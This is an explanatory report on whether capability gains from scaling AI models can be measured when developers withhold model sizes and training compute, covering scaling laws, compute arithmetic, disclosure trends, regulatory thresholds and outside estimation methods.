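# Can capability gains from scaling be measured when model sizes and training budgets are not disclosed?

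## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Scaling an AI model means training it with more computation, in practice by making the model larger and giving it more text to learn from. Since 2020, researchers have had good evidence that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way as computation grows, and AI companies have planned their spending around this pattern. Forecasters and regulators want to know how much each further increase in computation improves a model's capabilities. Outsiders have trouble finding out because the leading developers now rarely publish how large their models are or how much computation they used to train them.

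A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, which teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. The base model is the model after pretraining but before post-training. Post-training now usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The computation a finished model uses each time it answers is called inference compute. Computation is measured throughout in FLOPs, or floating-point operations,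 such as single additions or multiplications.

### A counterfactual, and the comparison that stands in for it

A capability gain from scaling is a counterfactual quantity, the improvement that would result from using more training compute with the same methods. Let S(C, M) be the score of a model trained with compute C and methods M, where M includes the architecture, the kind of data and the post-training. The gain from scaling is S(C₂, M₁) − S(C₁, M₁). Outsiders see the gain from one release to the next, S(C₂, M₂) − S(C₁, M₁), which may also reflect changes in methods.

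These can differ by the whole amount. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared two models from the laboratory DeepMind. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for the same total compute. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Someone who saw only the scores, and assumed that the newer model had the bigger budget, would have credited scaling with 7.6 points that came almost entirely from splitting the same budget differently. (Chinchilla also had a slightly different optimizer, tokenizer and data mix.)

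Most releases are less clear-cut than that. The largest Llama 3 model used almost 50 times the pretraining compute of the largest Llama 2. It also learned from better-filtered data, and its new tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17, so each training token covers about a quarter more text. The Llama Team names data quality and diversity, along with scale, as the main causes of the improvement. That is probably right, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

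The closest public approximation to the counterfactual is a family of models that one developer trains in several sizes with the same recipe. The three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, scored 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3% on MMLU after post-training. Training compute rose about ninefold from the smallest model to the middle one, and about sixfold from the middle one to the largest. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of scale, because Meta used the largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which presumably narrowed the gaps.

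"The same kind of data" can mean the same mixture and filtering, but not the same amount of text, because more compute normally means more tokens. High-quality text is running short, and developers increasingly train on the same documents several times. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, estimated that four passes over the same text were worth between 3.0 and 3.9 passes over fresh text for a model of 134 million parameters, so at four passes repeated text was worth less than fresh text, but not much less.

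### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

The standard rule for training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derive it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find how each parameter should change, which takes roughly twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N per token and 6ND for the run.

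For Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is also the figure Meta gives. It covers pretraining only.

The rule is an approximation that leaves out the operations a model uses to compare tokens with one another. These operations take more compute as the text gets longer. The omission is about 4% for Llama 3.1 405B, calculated by putting the model's published dimensions into Kaplan and colleagues' fuller expression. For Gopher, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth less than the 5.76 × 10²³ that Hoffmann and colleagues give as the true count. Errors of this size hardly matter when the inputs are public.

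The rule does need one correction for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those that process any one token. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI, 2026) applies the rule this way to Trinity Large, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. With 17 trillion tokens, the active count gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total count would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, about 31 times too much, and would place the model above Llama 3.1 405B in training compute.

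### What the scaling laws established

The usual measure of a base model is its pretraining loss, the average error of its next-token predictions on text kept out of training. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, its loss is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute is about 0.05, so ten times the compute, allocated well, lowers the loss by only about 11%.

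Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the relation in the form that most later work uses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the penalty for using only N parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate the five constants E, A, B, a and b by training many small models and fitting a curve to their losses. The constants are specific to a dataset and training recipe, so a new recipe needs a new fit.

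The formula can be used to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Since C = 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. If N is too large, the data term dominates the loss, and if N is too small, the size term does. At the best split, model size grows as C raised to the power b/(a+b), and data grows as C raised to the power a/(a+b). When a and b are about equal, both powers are about one half, so a model trained with a hundred times the compute should have about ten times the parameters and use about ten times the tokens.

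Kaplan and colleagues had instead estimated that the best model size grew with compute as C^0.73, so they advised spending most of any new budget on a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the exponent in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller as a run goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss at the end of a schedule planned for that shorter length, and this biased the results toward size over data. Kaplan and colleagues also used many models with under 100 million parameters.

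The equal-growth result has held up better than the precision first reported for it. The interval reported for the third estimate, 0.454 to 0.455, was far narrower than the spread among the three methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, challenges the reported intervals. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also varies. It was 20 for Chinchilla, but about 41 in the Llama Team's own fit, which pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its budget.

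All of this concerns loss, but users care about what a model can do. The two are fairly closely related on average. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error over 17 benchmarks to within one percentage point, using experiments with a twentieth of the compute. The prediction applies among models that share training data, and single benchmarks were harder to predict than the average.

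### Why size is a poor guide to compute

Hoffmann and colleagues' optimum gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token to train and 2N per token to run, so running it uses more compute in total than training did once it has processed over three times as many tokens in service as in training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that point comes at about 47 trillion tokens. A developer that expects heavy use does better to train a smaller model on more data, accepting a somewhat higher loss than the lowest possible for the same training budget.

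Gadre and colleagues define over-training as training a model on more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. Scaling laws still hold for over-trained models. Gadre and colleagues used experiments with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which is 32 times the optimal ratio.

Training models on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter is now normal. Huang and colleagues collected 257 base models whose reports state both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. Among mixture-of-experts models, the median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

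The table applies C = 6ND to seven models with public counts, in order of compute.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
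| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion active) | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 8B took more compute to train than Gopher, which is 35 times its size, and Qwen3-8B took more than Trinity Large, which is 50 times its size. For the median dense model of 1 to 10 billion parameters, assuming Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would understate compute by a factor of 52. That median comes from developers who publish both parameter and token counts. Closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service, may have a different ratio of tokens to parameters.

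### Three ways to spend more compute

So far "scaling" has meant more pretraining, but people now also use it for more reinforcement learning and more inference compute. The curve of returns has a different shape for each.

For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

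R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᵏ)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and k is the steepness of the curve. With k = 1, the model makes 91% of that gain by ten times C_mid and 99% by a hundred times. The ceiling depends on the recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curve is right, the old recipe could not have reached 0.61 with any amount of compute.

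These curves have also been tested over a much smaller range of compute than the pretraining laws. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly forecast the next 50,000, a doubling of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports reliable extrapolation to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less regular results in coding and planning. By contrast, the Llama Team used small runs of at most 10²² FLOP, together with the older Llama 2 models, to forecast its largest model's score on a science-question benchmark. The forecast was only slightly low, although that model used 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run.

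Reinforcement learning used to take a small share of training compute. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek. They also report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. A tenfold increase from a share like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would bring it to more than a third of pretraining compute, and 6ND, which covers only pretraining, would no longer approximate total training compute.

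More inference compute can raise a model's score without further training. The model can write out longer reasoning before it answers, or attempt the problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, count k attempts by a model with N parameters as 2Nk FLOP per token. With 140 billion FLOP per token, a 70-billion-parameter model gets one attempt and a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten. If the small model solves a problem 10% of the time, ten attempts raise its chance to 65%, provided there is a way to pick out the correct answer. When inference is counted this way, the best pretraining plan shifts heavily towards small, over-trained models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues trained only models with fewer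 than a billion parameters, so their advice for frontier budgets is an extrapolation.

For measurement, the trouble is that a new release may combine all three kinds of spending, and its benchmark score is a single number.

### Effective compute and the two unknowns

Better methods and data let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. This algorithmic progress is commonly combined with training compute, C, to give effective compute, C × f, where the efficiency factor f is how many times more compute a reference method would have needed for the same result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, combining a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute with a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

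The scope of f varies between authors. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) define effective parameters and effective data from the scaling law and derive effective compute from them. They deliberately exclude post-training, so an f defined this way will not account for a release's gains from better reinforcement learning.

Measured values of f also depend on the baseline. DatologyAI, which works on data curation, reports that its 3-billion-parameter model beat LFM-2.5-1.2B on multilingual tests with about a tenth of the compute. At face value, f is at least 10, but some of that saving comes from how the baseline's compute was split between parameters and tokens, not from better data. LFM-2.5-1.2B was trained on roughly 24,000 tokens per parameter, an extreme case of over-training, and a larger model trained on fewer tokens would have made better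 use of the same FLOP.

The factor f need not be one number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method matches the old method's result at C while using only C/f(C). In the paper's comparison, the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If a method helps more at large scale, then extra compute produces a larger gain for a developer who already has the method, and S(C₂, M₁) − S(C₁, M₁) will differ from S(C₂, M₂) − S(C₁, M₂). Any statement about the gain from scaling therefore has to specify which developer's methods are held fixed.

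Suppose a new closed model performs as though its effective compute had grown tenfold. The developer could have used ten times the FLOP with the old methods, or twice the FLOP with methods five times as efficient. An outsider doesn't know how much compute the developer used or how much of the improvement came from that compute.

This report starts with training compute, because nobody can assign compute a share of the credit for capability gains without some idea of how much was used. It covers what developers still disclose, then outside estimates of training compute, then estimates of model size based on a model's answers, price and speed. Next, it considers how to measure capability using benchmarks on a common scale and, less certainly, users' reports and votes. Published pretraining loss may serve in place of the missing compute figures. Trying to separate the effect of scaling from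 everything else that changed is worthwhile only after these steps, so the report leaves it until last.

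## What developers disclose, and to whom

OpenAI's published paper on GPT-3 in 2020 gave the parameter and token counts, listed the sources of the training text with the share each contributed, and tabulated the training compute for every model in the family. DeepMind disclosed about as much about Gopher and Chinchilla over the next two years.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, broke with this practice by omitting the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and data. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. The report does include a scaling curve to show that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from far smaller runs, but the curve gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so a reader can't recover the absolute amount. Two months later, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2, although it had published the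 size and compute of the original PaLM in 2022.

### The reasons for secrecy, and the replies

The competitive argument for withholding training compute has some force. A rival can already measure a closed model's capability by buying access and running benchmarks. If it also knew the training compute, it could work out how efficient the other company's methods were. Suppose a company needed 10²⁶ FLOP to reach some score and learned that a competitor had reached it with 2 × 10²⁵. It would know that a fivefold reduction in compute was possible and worth looking for. Outsiders need this same number, the efficiency factor f, to separate the effect of scaling from that of better methods, but making it public would also reveal it to rivals.

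The safety argument is also mostly about competition. Anything that helps other companies train stronger models sooner leaves less time to make those models safe. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, made a version of this argument to a British parliamentary committee in December. White wrote that the company had kept some details of its research confidential because they were commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers.

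Critics reply that knowing a fivefold saving exists doesn't tell a rival how to get it, and that a single total for compute reveals much less than a description of the architecture or the data. They add that companies benefit commercially from the secrecy they defend on safety grounds, so outsiders can't tell how much safety matters to the decision. Some developers also do disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no criteria. For 82 of the criteria in the first edition, at least one developer met the requirement, according to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023). But these disclosures were spread across different companies. Only two of the ten models scored above 50, and the average was 37. The results show that most kinds of disclosure are possible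 for at least one developer, but they are weaker evidence about the leading companies, which have the most to lose.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the five companies it scored from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, all landed in the middle of the ranking. The paper suggests this is because big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

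### What the public can see in late 2026

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies for transparency and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of that drop may come from changes in the criteria and in the set of companies, so it doesn't measure how much any one company's disclosure has declined. Training compute was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) summarizes the best recent count of compute disclosures, which comes from the website Our World in Data. About half of the models have no compute figure because researchers cannot produce even a rough estimate. Most of the rest have only indirect estimates from the research group Epoch AI, and these can be off by up to a factor of 30. On the timeline of leading models, no figure comes directly from a developer, and almost every model from the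 past year lacks even a crude estimate.

A factor of 30 is very large. The smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models differ in training compute by a factor of about 53, and the smallest can run on a laptop while the largest needs a server full of chips. Comparing two releases also compounds the errors. If each estimate could be 30 times too high or too low, a true tenfold increase could appear as anything from a 90-fold decrease to a 9,000-fold increase. Those are the extremes, and errors in the same direction would partly cancel, but estimates this loose are of little use for measuring how much a particular increase in compute improved capability.

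Open-weight models are better documented, though their documentation isn't reliably improving either. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documents for 41 releases from 17 model families. Of these, 27 were open-weight models, and the other 14 also released training code and data or enough information to reproduce them. The study scored each release on 24 pretraining criteria from the transparency index, four of them about compute, and gave one point for each criterion the documents fully met.

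The average score was 8.9 out of 24. Open-weight releases averaged 5.2 and the more open group 16.1, partly because of how Islam and Zaman defined the groups. They compared each release with the one before it in the same family, in 24 pairs. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Compute criteria accounted for ten losses and six gains. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases.

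The same total could reflect different disclosures. The second and third versions of OLMo, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, both scored 17. The third gained credit for naming its hardware but lost the credit the second had received for reporting the compute of its final training run.

Only two of the 41 releases met that last criterion. Some of the others gave GPU-hours or a compute budget, but not the method used to calculate it or the training stages it covered. Outsiders can still usually get a fair estimate of pretraining compute from 6ND, because 37 of the 41 releases stated the size of their training data and anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. The sample probably overstates how much developers disclose, because a release normally needed a technical report to qualify. It also contains no closed models, for which outsiders typically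 know neither N nor D.

Some developers have recently begun to publish other information instead of model sizes and training budgets. In November and December 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a curve of pretraining loss over time. Anthropic's appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

### What the law gives regulators

Three laws use training compute to identify models that need closer attention. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In both states, the heaviest duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

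| Law | Threshold | What the developer must provide | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks of crossing; parameter count and training compute on request | The European Commission's AI Office; national authorities on request |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and reports of serious safety incidents | The public sees the framework and model reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
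| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | A safety framework and reports of serious safety incidents | The public sees the framework; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports |

Of the three, only the EU law lets a regulator obtain the numbers themselves. An annex to the Act requires a developer's technical documentation to include the model's architecture, number of parameters and training compute. The developer keeps this documentation and must provide it if the AI Office or a national authority asks. The duty covers general-purpose models well below the 10²⁵ threshold, and the Commission's guidelines set the lower boundary at about 10²³ FLOP. Officials must protect trade secrets in what they receive. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, the legal category that the 10²⁵ threshold helps define, but the list need not include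 compute figures.

California's law mostly covers safety practices. A large developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and must periodically send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. None of these disclosures has to include a FLOP count. The law exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from public-records requests, and lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. New York's law is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports.

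An outsider who hears that a model has crossed a threshold learns only a lower bound on its training compute. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is over the European threshold of 10²⁵ and under the American one of 10²⁶. If someone knew only those two facts about a closed model, the best single guess would be the geometric midpoint, about 3.2 × 10²⁵, which would be wrong by a factor of about 3.2 at most. That would be far better than many current estimates. Above 10²⁶ there is no further threshold to provide an upper bound, so a model at 1.1 × 10²⁶ has the same legal status as one at 10²⁷.

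Outsiders learn an upper bound on training compute only when a company volunteers one, as Anthropic did when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Even a lower bound can be hard to infer, because if a developer publishes a safety report for every new model, whatever its size, outsiders can't tell which reports the law required.

### What an outside evaluator saw at Anthropic

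Developers can also show their figures to someone they trust. The fullest example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. Anthropic gave it access to internal records and staff from mid-August to late October. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the material included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Measuring gains from scaling requires both compute and capability data, and few outsiders have had access to the two together.

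Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3. METR's main benchmark analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and found a speedup of 1.9. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

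*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration. METR's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI help with research accounted for most of it, roughly 80% by October.

METR ruled out compute as the cause of the *speedup*, but compute could still be causing a good part of the progress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that capability used to rise by 10 points a year, 6 of them from growing compute, and now rises by 20. If compute is growing at the same rate as before and has the same effect, it still contributes 6 points. Its share has fallen from 60% to 30%, and it explains none of the increase from 10 to 20. METR's finding doesn't establish whether the real starting share was 60% or 20%, which anyone measuring the gains from scaling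 would want to know.

Readers cannot check the finding either. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on what was removed. METR reports that it could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

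In late November, a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

In one case, readers can compare a developer's public account with its private one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Brinsa reports that the private central estimate was just under two, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was strictly accurate but suggested a lower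 number, and METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Other rounded or qualitative statements by developers deserve some of the same caution, since usually nobody outside the company has seen the number behind them.

### Shares and dollars

Anthropic has also published some figures about its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, proposed three measures that developers could report regularly: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic included the third partly because compute is among the easiest research inputs to verify.

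Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it spent on AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, and that AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both figures are shares of a total, so they would be the same if Anthropic had doubled its research compute and kept the same division. They also cover one week of the company's research, whereas a large training run can last for months, and they don't assign any compute to a particular model. They are useful for tracking priorities but not for estimating how much compute went into a release.

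Investors get compute totals, but in dollars. Anthropic's IPO filing reports $8.9 billion in compute spending for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development, and that the company estimated less than a third went to serving customers. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

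The research spending that companies report to investors is probably the most trustworthy information, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. To estimate training compute from it, one also has to know what the company paid per FLOP and what share of the research budget went into the final training of a given model rather than into experiments, abandoned runs and models still in progress.

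### The proposal to publish training compute

Ritchie and colleagues at Our World in Data want developers to publish one number for each model, the compute used to train it. They argue that if progress comes mostly from more compute, then chip factories, data centers and power grids, which take years to build, limit how fast AI can improve. If progress comes mostly from better methods, it could speed up with much less warning. Nobody outside the companies and a few regulators can tell which is the case. Ritchie points out that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised more openness, and that their companies already have this number for regulatory reporting and could release it in a day.

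Kevin Lacker objected in a comment on Ritchie's article that companies count FLOP differently, so their figures wouldn't be consistent, and that a FLOP on an older chip isn't worth the same as one on the newest hardware. How much these differences matter depends on their source.

Hardware by itself matters least, because training a given model on a given text takes the same number of multiplications on any chip, even if a newer one performs them faster and more cheaply. But recent chips can also work at lower precision, storing each number in 8 bits or fewer instead of 16, and they do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. For the same 8-bit run, a developer that counts every operation equally could therefore report twice as many operations as a developer that converts to 16-bit equivalents.

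Developers can also disagree about which operations to include in a compute total. To save memory, many training runs discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. A run that repeats the whole forward calculation performs 8ND operations instead of 6ND, a third more, to produce the same model.

Companies may also differ on which training stages they count. Including reinforcement learning would add 37.5% to the total for a model that devoted ten times DeepSeek-R1-Zero's share to it. If two companies differed on all three of these points, always in the same direction, their figures for identical models would differ by a factor of about 3.7 (1.33 × 2 × 1.375). That gap is a real problem, but without disclosure, most of the leading models have either no figure at all or one that could be wrong by a factor of 30.

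The objection is stronger when one model helps train another. Llama 3.1 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP of pretraining, and Meta then used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve it. Including the larger model's training would multiply the total by about 54. Few people would count it that way, but some of the small model's ability comes from the large one, and the pretraining figure alone doesn't show that. The EU Act counts compute spent on generating synthetic training data as well as on fine-tuning, while California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that operates in both places may need to keep two totals for the same model.

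These difficulties do not justify withholding everything. A developer could give separate compute figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, state the numerical precision, and name any larger model that its model learned from. Consistency between companies also matters less than consistency within one, because measuring the gain from scaling mostly means comparing one developer's models with each other. If a company always counts repeated operations, each of its totals is a third too high, but the ratio between any two is still correct.

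## Estimating training compute from outside

When a developer publishes no compute figure, most people use an estimate from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models. According to *Estimation*, the database's methods page, Epoch records a developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise its researchers calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data, or multiply the speed of the hardware by the length of the training run. When they know too little for either method, they may infer compute from benchmark scores. Epoch also has a formula for converting compute into dollars, which outsiders can invert to estimate FLOP from a budget.

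Epoch's conventions for totaling training compute may differ from a developer's. Epoch includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that the developer built on, and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. It counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

### Counting operations

Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips ran. For most language models, counting means applying C = 6ND. A model with 400 billion active parameters that trained on 40 trillion tokens would have used

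6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

D is the number of tokens processed, so ten trillion tokens of text read four times also count as 40 trillion.

Epoch can also add up the operations layer by layer, as it does for the original 2017 transformer, which needed about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP to process a token. Training takes three times that per token, and the run covered 7.5 billion tokens, so the total is 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the model's 213 million parameters, 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third more. Most of the excess comes from the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. Their entries count as parameters, but looking one up takes no multiplication. These tables are a much smaller share of a large modern model, so the discrepancy mostly disappears.

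For a closed model, an outsider has to estimate both N and D. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of knowing each to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they will sometimes partly cancel, so the combined error is smaller than 3 × 3 = 9. Errors that multiply become errors that add once they are expressed as logarithms, and independent errors add as the square root of the sum of their squares:

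√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)²) = √2 × ln 3 ≈ 1.55, and e^1.55 ≈ 4.7.

The estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁵ has a 90% interval from about 2.0 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁶. The low end is about twice the European legal threshold, and the high end is more than four times the American one.

The factor of 4.7 assumes that the errors are independent, and often they aren't. Analysts rarely have direct evidence about the amount of training data. If they instead assume a fixed number of tokens per parameter, their compute estimate grows with the square of model size, so overestimating the size by a factor of three means overestimating compute by a factor of nine.

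### Chips, time and utilization

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the length of the run in seconds, and by utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch puts typical utilization for large runs at 30% to 50%. For 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running for 90 days at 35% utilization, the calculation is

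100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Sometimes a developer discloses most of the inputs to the estimate. OpenAI wrote that training iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took roughly 2,500 V100-days (a V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day). Epoch assumed that training used 16-bit arithmetic and ran at 30% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and estimated a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

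For recent closed models, analysts have to infer the inputs from news reports and what they know about data centers. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay about future growth in training compute, estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on roughly 24,000 A100 chips, which would take about 92 days at 35% utilization. It estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each used about 100,000 H100 chips and possibly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or around twice that many FLOP if the developers trained in a lower-precision format.

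The number format often affects the estimate more than utilization does. If the 100,000 chips in the example had been running in FP8, an 8-bit format, instead of the 16-bit BF16, they would have performed 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the same utilization instead of 2.7 × 10²⁶. Typical utilization ranges from 30% to 50%, which changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.7. Estimates based on model size and training data don't depend on the number format, so an analyst who can use both methods can partly check which format was used.

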